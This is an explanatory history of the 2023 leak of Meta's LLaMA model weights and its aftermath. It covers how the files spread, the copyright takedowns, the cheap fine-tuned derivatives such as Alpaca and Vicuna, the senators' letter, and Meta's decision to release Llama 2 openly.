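# The March 2023 LLaMA weights leak and the end of gated research release

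## How was LLaMA released, and how did its weights get out?

LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered them to researchers as downloadable files and approved applicants case by case. About a week later, an anonymous user of 4chan, a lightly moderated message board, posted a link that let anyone download the same files without applying. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies, but the copies kept spreading. That July, Meta offered the next model, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it, including businesses.

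People often describe the LLaMA leak as the breakdown of controlled release for AI models. Whether that description is accurate depends a lot on what Meta controlled.

### Weights, and the ways of releasing them

A language model estimates which word or piece of a word (a "token") is likely to come next in a text, and it can write whole pages by adding a token and predicting again. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. They start out random, and training on an enormous body of text adjusts them to improve the predictions. The code that runs the model is short by comparison and often public. Someone with both the weights and the code can run the model on their own machines without the maker's knowledge, and can alter it.

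LLaMA was released as a set of base models, which only continue text. To get a fact from a base model, a user types the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Peru is", and the model finishes it. A chatbot like ChatGPT has also been fine-tuned, meaning that its developers trained an existing model on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or declines certain requests. Fine-tuning requires the weights but costs far less than the original training, so anyone who has a base model's weights can make derivative models that its developer never planned.

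By early 2023, developers had released models in several ways. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with a small version and holding back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model until November while it watched for misuse. For GPT-3, in 2020, it switched to hosted access, in which the model stays on the company's servers and customers send it text. The Decoder, a German AI news site, pointed out that this lets OpenAI control applications and filter violent or sexual content. It also lets the company cut a customer off. In May 2022, Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, to researchers who asked for them. Other groups published everything. The education company DeepLearning.AI judged in a news item, *Runaway LLaMA*, that two such projects, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, had so far done much more good than harm.

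Releasing weights on request is technically publication to a small audience, though it looks like a compromise between hosting a model and publishing it. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor their use or withdraw them, and can rely only on the licence and the good faith of the people who accepted it.

### What Meta had built

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe models of 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, usually labelled 7B, 13B, 33B (or 30B) and 65B. They trained the two smaller ones on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

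Those are deliberately very large amounts of text for models of that size. Earlier research at DeepMind had worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more data, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training a small model for longer than the formula advises takes more compute than training a larger one to the same performance, but the small model takes less to run, so with enough use it needs less overall. Their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

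The main result was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which OpenAI had published a GPT-3 score. It scored 78.1 against GPT-3's 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 79.2 against 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. It scored about a point lower than GPT-3 on both PIQA and OpenBookQA. The GPT-3 scores were copied from its own paper and were for the 2020 base model, so the comparison does not show that LLaMA matched ChatGPT. The 65B model was roughly level with the best unreleased models from DeepMind and Google, though it trailed both by a few percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test across many subjects.

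The LLaMA weights differed from earlier open models in their quality for their size. Anyone could already download BLOOM, which is larger than any LLaMA model, but Touvron and colleagues wrote that neither it nor the other open models they listed, OPT and GPT-NeoX, was competitive with the better closed models. LLaMA-13B ran on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

### Why there was a gate

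In November 2022, three months before LLaMA's release, Meta researchers put up a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and released the model openly. Users soon got it to cite papers that did not exist and describe the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). Asked why LLaMA came with restrictions, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that the last time Meta had made such a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

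The New York Times (2023), citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the release also met resistance inside Meta. LeCun's team in Paris had a model called Genesis almost ready and wanted to release it as open source. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, reminding Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of the years of uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open approach could draw more scrutiny from regulators already focused on Meta. Zuckerberg, rattled by ChatGPT, wanted to release something quickly, and Meta released Genesis as LLaMA. Gated access looks like a compromise between the two camps, although the Times does not report that anyone proposed it as one.

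Meta's official reason for the restrictions, given in its 24 February announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta AI, 2023), was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". LeCun's explanation and the lawyers' worries, by contrast, were mostly about blame. The two aims call for different restrictions. Restrictions that allow a leak do badly at preventing misuse, but they may still help a company that wants to be able to say it did not give the model to everybody.

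### How the gate worked

Applicants requested the weights through a Google form linked in the paper. Academic researchers, industrial research laboratories, and people affiliated with government, civil society or academia were eligible, and Meta promised to decide case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. Successful applicants got a download link, apparently a separate one for each person. The inference code, which loads the weights and generates text, was already public on GitHub, so outsiders lacked only the weights.

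The New York Times reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. It did not date the 4,000 figure, so it is uncertain how many people had a download link in the first week.

Even a few hundred would have been a lot of people to rely on. If, for illustration, each of the 4,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the probability that nobody did would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. Careful vetting lowers the individual risk, but gated release fails if even one recipient leaks the files, and a leak can't be undone.

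### The leak, 2 to 5 March

The coverage disagrees about the day. Analytics India Magazine has a user called "llamanon" posting a torrent on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on the Thursday, which is 16:15 UTC on 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also has Friday. Time zones do not reconcile them, at least for American outlets: at that hour it was late morning on 2 March in New York. The Thursday report is the one with a clock time, so 2 March is the better date for the post, and Friday may be when the link began to travel. (Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) repeats the Thursday time in nearly the same words, so it probably does not count as a second witness.)

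A torrent is a small file or link that lets people download from one another instead of from a central server. Each person who downloads can become a new source, so switching off one machine doesn't stop the sharing. Somebody soon filed a pull request, a proposed edit, on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent to its instructions. Tech Newsday gives the title as "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The proposed text put the torrent next to Meta's application form.

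Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found a working Meta download link in one of the torrent's files. In a written interview with The Verge on 6 March, Presser described starting the download, finding it slow, and looking through the files that had already arrived. The link was the original one that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, and whoever made the torrent had left it in, seemingly by accident. It required no further proof of identity, so while it stayed live, anyone who had it could download LLaMA from Meta's own servers.

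Presser announced the find on Twitter and put a download script on GitHub, in a repository called *llama-dl*. The running log he kept there as shawwn covers the night of 4 to 5 March. Meta had closed the link by 2:43 a.m. US Central time, within about two hours of the announcement. By 3:58 a.m. Presser had copied the whole set to R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare, and pointed the script there. R2 does not charge for downloads, whereas most storage companies charge for every gigabyte, which would have meant thousands of dollars for a popular model.

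The link is also the best clue to who leaked the weights. Presser reasoned that the leaker was an outside applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could find the name by checking the link against its list. This is plausible but relies on a guess about Meta's records. Even if Meta could identify the person it sent the link to, that person may have shared it with someone else who made the torrent. No name has become public, and Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge.

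### How cheap the copy was

The four models have 117.4 billion parameters in total (6.7 + 13.0 + 32.5 + 65.2). Meta stored each parameter as a two-byte (16-bit) number, so the full set should take up about 234.8 gigabytes. Presser's file list adds up to 235,164,838,073 bytes. The difference is under 0.2 per cent, and rounding in the published parameter counts accounts for nearly all of it.

So all four models fitted on an ordinary portable hard drive. Presser's script downloaded them over Meta's own link in 19 minutes and 21 seconds. By contrast, training the 65B model alone took 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours, according to Touvron and colleagues. At the $2 an hour that Presser quoted for renting an A100, that comes to about $2 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and the three other models.

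Running the largest model was harder than copying it, because at two bytes per parameter it needs about 130 gigabytes of memory, more than any single A100 has. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, cuts this to about 65 gigabytes at eight bits per weight. By 5 March Presser was quoting a user who had the eight-bit version running on one rented 80-gigabyte A100 for $1.50 an hour. Within days a programmer's llama.cpp project had the smaller models running on laptops.

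### Was it the real thing?

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and told The Verge that they matched. Presser's repository contains a second, arguably stronger check. A torrent includes a cryptographic fingerprint of every piece of its contents, and torrent software will not share pieces that don't match. When Presser pointed a torrent program at files that came directly from Meta, it started sharing them at once, which meant that they were identical to the leaked files.

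If Di Ferrante's match was exact, two recipients had received the same bytes, so Meta had not hidden an individual mark in each person's copy. Only the stray link could then be traced to a particular recipient.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the current release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). The company also said it would not stop its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", since the general public still could not readily use it while any malicious actor who looked for it could. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of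 global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to contain the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### The takedowns, and whether anyone can own weights

Meta turned to copyright law to get the weights taken down. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a rights holder can send a website a notice demanding that it remove material, without a judge reviewing the notice first. A site that complies promptly gains protection from being sued itself. On 6 March Meta had copies removed from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

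Meta took larger action two weeks later. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove Presser's llama-dl and alleged that most of its forks, the copies other users had made, infringed to the same extent. GitHub published the notice on 21 March and applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. This achieved less than the number suggests, because the repository held only a short script and a page of explanation. The weights were on Cloudflare's machines and on the computers of everyone sharing the torrent, where a notice to GitHub had no force.

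It was also doubtful whether Meta held a copyright in the weights. US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but an optimisation procedure set all 117 billion numbers. The money and labour Meta spent would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort without creativity earns no copyright. The law also excludes methods and systems, and weights are arguably just part of a working machine. Meta's staff did choose the training texts, their proportions and the model's design, and American law protects creative selection in a compilation. It also protects software, even though software is functional. But those choices shape the weights only indirectly, and nobody could identify them by reading the numbers.

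A weaker argument held that nobody could own LLaMA because its training data was public. Publicly available data can still be under copyright. LLaMA's included Books3, a collection Presser had compiled that contained many books still under copyright. Their authors might have claims against Meta, but that would not mean Meta had no rights in the model. Observers did notice the awkwardness of a company training on other people's works without permission and then invoking copyright over the result.

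If copyright does not cover model weights, the research licence in a gated release is only a contract, and it binds only the applicants who agreed to it. Meta could then have pursued the leaker for breach, but not someone who got the files from a torrent without agreeing to the licence.

Presser contested the notice. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, that GitHub restored it, and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site restores content 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner goes to court, so the restoration was not a ruling on the copyright argument.

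## What did people build with the weights?

### A model in four gigabytes

On 10 March 2023, about a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a rewrite of Meta's inference code that runs on an ordinary computer processor. The main obstacle to running LLaMA at home was memory. Quantizing each weight from 16 bits to four shrinks the 7B model, which has 6.7 billion weights, from 13.4 gigabytes to 3.35. The 65B model shrinks from about 130 gigabytes to 32.6, small enough to fit in the memory of an expensive laptop.

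Four bits can represent only 16 values, so llama.cpp split the weights into blocks of 32 and stored a separate scale for each block. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.14. Dividing by 7 gives a scale of 0.02. A weight of 0.047 is then 2.35 steps from zero, which rounds to 2. To use the weight, the program multiplies 2 by 0.02 and gets 0.04. One unusually large weight makes the steps too coarse for every other weight that shares its scale, and small blocks limit how many weights are affected.

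The scales take up room as well. Early versions of llama.cpp stored each as a 32-bit number, which adds one bit per weight, and 6.7 billion weights at five bits come to about 4.2 billion bytes. That is very close to what the programmer Simon Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, reported: a working model in a 4-gigabyte file. Willison's longer notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, list the file as 3.9 GB, down from 13. (File listings often count a gigabyte as 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, which explains the slightly lower figure.)

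Within days, people were running LLaMA on smaller machines, as Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March somebody ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, at ten seconds per token. At that speed a hundred-word answer takes about 20 minutes. An installer called Dalai came out the next day. On 13 March a Pixel 6 phone generated a token every 26 seconds, and a day later an older Pixel 5 generated one per second.

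All of these ran the base model, which was awkward to use. When Willison asked for pun names for a coffee shop run by otters, the 7B model suggested "The Stag and Doe Café" and names featuring other animals, but no otters. Willison also could not find a prompt to make it summarise a text.

### Alpaca

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, fixes this. Paying people to write the examples is expensive, so *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used another model to write them. The Stanford team showed 175 human-written examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a hosted model that already followed instructions, and asked it for more. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. That is 24 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta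 had used to train the model.

The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result, but cautioned that the test was small and not very diverse. Even if all 179 judgements were independent, the result would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 43 to 58 per cent. Alpaca also made up facts more noticeably than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

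Stanford put a public demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the output. The team soon took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose of publicising the research.

Some readers thought the method behind *Alpaca* mattered more than the model. A discussion on the forum LessWrong quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, arguing that people had not realised how big a deal it was. He argued that any company selling wide access to its model, even through a paid interface, was letting competitors nearly clone it. If he was right, keeping the weights on a server protected a model much less than it seemed to.

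### Vicuna and its judge

ChatGPT users had been posting their conversations on a website called ShareGPT, which made them free training data. LMSYS, a group of students and academics from Berkeley and four other universities, collected about 70,000 of these conversations and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, training the 13B model took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300, and the 7B model cost about $140. The group rented cheaper spare cloud capacity that the provider could reclaim at any time; without it, the 13B run would have cost around $1,000.

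LMSYS tested Vicuna by having GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, write 80 questions and score the chatbots' answers out of ten. Vicuna-13B got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent, and LMSYS used the headline "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage makes Vicuna look better than it was, because few answers scored near zero. Even untuned LLaMA-13B, which often fails to follow instructions, got 513 points out of 800. The question-by-question results are more informative. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as at least equal to ChatGPT's on 45 per cent of the questions.

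GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna and ChatGPT depended on which answer it read first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3 per cent of questions when its answer came first and on 23.8 per cent when it came second. The verdict changed on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt told GPT-4 to ignore the order. Only four verdicts changed between Vicuna and Alpaca, which were further apart in quality. GPT-4's verdicts could therefore separate a clearly better chatbot from a worse one, but they were poor evidence that two chatbots were nearly equal.

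The Vicuna group later studied the method properly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They confirmed the order effect and found that GPT-4 marked maths badly. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem that it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer cut the failures to three. GPT-4 was still a decent stand-in for human preferences, though these don't necessarily favour the correct answer. With ties left out, it agreed with human judges 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another (81 per cent).

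### LoRA and QLoRA

Alpaca and Vicuna both came from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight and needs several data-centre processors. A cheaper method had existed since 2021, when Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, then at Microsoft, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them. A language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the output is then

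h = Wx + BAx

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B can be 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The 8 is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of the inputs and outputs, which here is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. W has 16,777,216 values, 256 times as many. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model.

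LoRA works because adapting a trained model to a new task apparently takes only a fairly simple change. It saves memory mainly because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every number it trains and none for frozen ones. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In March 2023 the programmer Eric Wang's Alpaca-LoRA project used the method to train an Alpaca-like model on Stanford's examples in a few hours on one consumer graphics card.

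The frozen weights still took up a lot of memory at 16 bits each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored them at four bits instead. During training, the program converts each block of weights back to 16 bits when it is used in a calculation, and updates only the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits.

Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and eight for the running averages kept by the Adam optimizer. The QLoRA fine-tuning method needed less than 48 gigabytes, so one professional graphics card could fine-tune the 65B model in 24 hours. The 33B model fitted on a 24-gigabyte consumer card.

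Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the 16 available four-bit values closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. They also quantized the scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and compressing the scales reduces this to 0.127 bits, saving about three gigabytes on the 65B model. On MMLU, the exam-style test, the four-bit versions averaged 53.1 per cent across the LLaMA sizes, compared with 53.0 for ordinary 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues lacked the resources to check QLoRA against full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B.

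### Did the copies match ChatGPT?

QLoRA came with an even bolder claim of parity than Vicuna's. Guanaco, a 65B chatbot that Dettmers and colleagues trained on volunteers' conversations, got 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on the 80 Vicuna questions, with GPT-4 judging in both orders. Yet its MMLU score had slipped from 63.4 before fine-tuning to 62.2 after. Dettmers and colleagues themselves wrote that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy enough to measure such things accurately. When they asked Guanaco to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then listed some factors, which were wrong. (The answer is 3 × 13 × 47. The correction printed in their paper is wrong too.)

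The most direct test was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

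The same kind of imitation training made the models worse at factual questions. On Natural Questions, a test of the sort of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA-13B fell from 20 to 15 and LLaMA-7B from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model improved results on this test, on MMLU and on a coding test, but adding more imitation data did not.

The raters were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, in a second answer, 83 per cent. GPT-4 rated the tone authoritative in 57 per cent of LLaMA's answers and 98 per cent of the imitator's. A rater with a few minutes and no expertise can see structure and confidence at once, but has to look up the facts. Gudibande and colleagues also left out coding questions because crowd workers could not check them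 reliably, and this may have helped the imitators too.

Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of Natural Questions, with ChatGPT's answers, LLaMA-13B scored 27. Yudkowsky's warning was therefore partly right. A competitor could cheaply copy a particular skill from a hosted model, as well as the model's manner, including its refusals of harmful requests. But the competitor couldn't copy its general knowledge, at least with models and data of that size.

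Fine-tuning on more conversation data did bring some improvement. When Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna on 370 million tokens of it, the 13B model's MMLU score rose from 47.0 to 52.1. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 70.0, so fine-tuning had closed a little over a fifth of the gap. Some of the gain may have come from practice at answering questions in the right form. Dettmers and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score by more than nine points by training it on a collection of academic exercises that resembles MMLU, but the resulting model was a poor chatbot.

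### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023, the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a business advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. The researcher argued that while Google and OpenAI were watching each other, open-source developers had overtaken both companies in speed and cost. The researcher credited the LLaMA leak with giving these developers their first really capable base model, and LoRA with letting them improve it in days for around $100. Because customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, the researcher wanted Google to work with outsiders, publish some weights of its own and depend less on giant models that are slow to improve. The memo also named Meta as the winner, since outside developers were improving its design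 for free.

The memo was one employee's opinion, not company policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge that July that it was genuine but its conclusions were wrong. It cited Vicuna's scores as evidence that the gap was closing, but those scores were weak evidence. Gudibande and colleagues, who cite the memo as an example of the view they set out to test, drew nearly the opposite commercial lesson: a company with a much stronger base model does have a moat, while one that only adds its own fine-tuning data to somebody else's model is easy to imitate. The memo was right that adapting a model had become very cheap, but a $100 improvement to LLaMA still depended on a base model that had been expensive to train.

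### Which projects needed the leak?

The university projects probably did not use the leaked weights. Neither Taori and colleagues at Stanford nor LMSYS explain how they got the weights, but academics could apply to Meta for them, and both groups acted as if they were bound by Meta's licence. The Stanford team published its examples and code but held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It later released only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, for non-commercial use.

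LMSYS took the same approach with Vicuna from the start. It subtracted each original weight from the corresponding Vicuna weight and published the differences, so users had to add LLaMA's weights back to get a working model. LMSYS said in its code repository, FastChat, that it did this to comply with Meta's licence. Guanaco's LoRA matrices, which Dettmers and colleagues released separately, also contain none of Meta's weights.

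These precautions kept the researchers within the licence but could not make anyone else comply, because adding the differences to a copy of LLaMA from the torrent works just as well. On 22 June 2023 LMSYS stopped releasing only the differences and posted complete Vicuna weights, still based on the first LLaMA.

Llama.cpp contained no weights, so Gerganov needed nobody's permission to publish it, but hobbyists who wanted to use it had to get the weights elsewhere. Willison's notes pointed readers to Meta's form or to the torrent in the "cheeky pull request" on GitHub. Few hobbyists were eligible to use the form. Nobody knows how many people used each source, but much of the tinkering in those weeks must have relied on leaked copies.

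The leak let people without Meta's approval use the Alpaca and Vicuna difference files. Had the weights not leaked, both models would probably still have come out at about the same time, but with files that only approved researchers could use.

### Replacements for LLaMA

The licence's ban on commercial use gave developers a reason to rebuild LLaMA from scratch, and Meta's paper described the training data in enough detail for them to imitate it. In April 2023 the company Together and several academic partners released RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that follows the paper's mix of web pages, code, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and questions from Stack Exchange. Together then trained its own 3B and 7B models and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. RedPajama also included Books3, so it shared some of LLaMA's legal problems.

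OpenLLaMA was a closer copy of LLaMA. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, two of the Berkeley researchers behind the imitation study, trained LLaMA's architecture from scratch on RedPajama's data. They completed 3B, 7B and 13B models by June, also under Apache 2.0. The models did about as well as the originals on most of the tests Geng and Liu ran. Both projects worked from a paper Meta had published openly, so they did not depend on the leak. They had little time to become established before Meta released Llama 2 in July.

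## What did the two senators ask, and why did Meta open its next model?

Six weeks before Llama 2 came out, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of the first LLaMA. They led a subcommittee that was holding hearings on AI regulation. In May they had heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agree with calls for a new regulatory agency.

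### The letter

The two senators wrote on 6 June 2023 on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), and they did not oppose open models in principle. They accepted that researchers can do things with a full model that are difficult with closed systems, and that a large community can find and fix a model's weaknesses. They also worried that a few big companies would dominate AI if nobody else had the technology. But they argued that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can update it and respond to abuse, whereas a released model stays available to criminals permanently.

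The senators charged that Meta should have known the weights would spread, given how little protected them, yet appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) added in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* that the company's vetting seemed to have been minimal.

It is hard to dispute that the spread was foreseeable, since restricting access depended on every approved researcher keeping the files private. The claim about risk assessment is less certain. Meta's lawyers had at least raised the danger of misuse before the release, according to The New York Times, but nothing public shows that Meta studied how likely a leak was or what would follow from one. The senators also complained that Meta's paper and model card (a short description of a model's uses and limits) offered little beyond measurements of bias. Meta had also tested for toxic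 and false statements, but such tests measure what a model writes rather than the consequences of a leak.

The senators ended with nine numbered questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer. Grouped by subject, they asked:

- how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, whom it had consulted, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards it had used or considered (question 1, in five parts)
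- what Meta had done since to limit the damage, and whether it was tracking misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at its own users (question 2)
- what it had done in training to keep the model from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime (question 3)
- whether the leak had changed its policies, and whether it had considered hosted access or a restricted environment on its own machines (questions 4 and 5)
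- whether some level of capability or size would make a model unfit for release, and whether Meta would publish its evaluations as OpenAI had for GPT-4 (questions 6 and 7)
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data, and when it used personal data for AI research in general (questions 8 and 9)

The question about hosted access was probably the best of these, because Meta had justified the release as a way to study bias, toxicity and misinformation. Researchers can measure those problems using only a model's output, although testing a fix usually requires changing the weights.

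### Checking the examples

Several of the letter's examples are weaker than they look. The senators wrote that Stanford had taken down Alpaca "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". They cited Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* but left out the costs. Stanford had given cost and Alpaca's weak content filter as reasons, and the filter lends some support to "troubling responses". Stanford had listed false statements among Alpaca's known faults from the start, but did not give them as a reason for closing the demo.

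Alpaca also did not come from the leak. VentureBeat reported that Meta had given Stanford the weights under its research licence. The senators could have made better use of a different passage, in which Taori and colleagues conceded that people who had the weights or trained a similar model could get around Alpaca's filter and watermark.

The letter misreports its one statistic. The senators wrote that deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". In the headline cited in their footnote, 96 per cent is the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. That count dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion existed. The senators also wrote that people had already used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, citing a Vice article with a headline about people "trying" to improve their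 matches.

The senators also claimed, without citing a source, that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA complied. That isn't surprising, because LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse anything. The senators could fairly answer that this lack of training was their complaint. But a fraudster can write such a note unaided, and could probably have got one from ChatGPT by leaving out the word "pretending". If LLaMA added a danger, it was that one person could produce thousands of these notes, each tailored to its victim, without any company noticing. The senators gave no evidence that this had happened.

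### The replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was a form of intimidation. In his reading, the senators had implied an "or else" without threatening to regulate, and the next step might be pressure on the companies that host open models, which would restrict open source without any law. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. He offered no evidence, and the letter's praise for competition doesn't fit his suggestion very well.

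Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of Together, disputed the senators' argument. Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. He also pointed out that people write malicious programs, yet society does not restrict programming languages. His point about cost is persuasive for bulk advertising, where every recipient gets the same text. It is less persuasive for the fraud in the senators' example, which depends on a convincing personal message and perhaps a conversation afterwards. Prakash also had a stake in the outcome, since Together was rebuilding LLaMA as a commercial open model.

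Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, and there appears to be no public answer from Meta to the nine questions. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. The following week, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

### The argument inside Meta

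By then, Meta's leaders had been debating whether to give the next model away. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model had surprised them. Developers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and some argued that an open model could support an entire industry. Goldman suggests, for example, that a law firm might want to train a model for legal work and own the result, and that a health-care company might want to keep control of its data. Meta's research licence did not allow these uses.

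These messages led to weekly calls. In a June 2026 talk in Paris (transcript on Dailymotion), LeCun said that Zuckerberg and about 40 other leaders argued about the question every week. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research lab, wanted a wide release. They expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, which would help the company catch up with its rivals. Bosworth also argued for openness.

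The objections were that Meta might be held liable if somebody used the model for a hacking spree, and that it would be hard to start charging customers once they were used to a free model. Executives could also point to how badly scientists had reacted to Galactica and the senators to LLaMA.

According to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, Zuckerberg consulted people on every side and then made the decision himself. LeCun remembers Zuckerberg announcing that Meta would open-source Llama 2 and adding, "Tell me how." French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* also quoted that line from the Paris talk.

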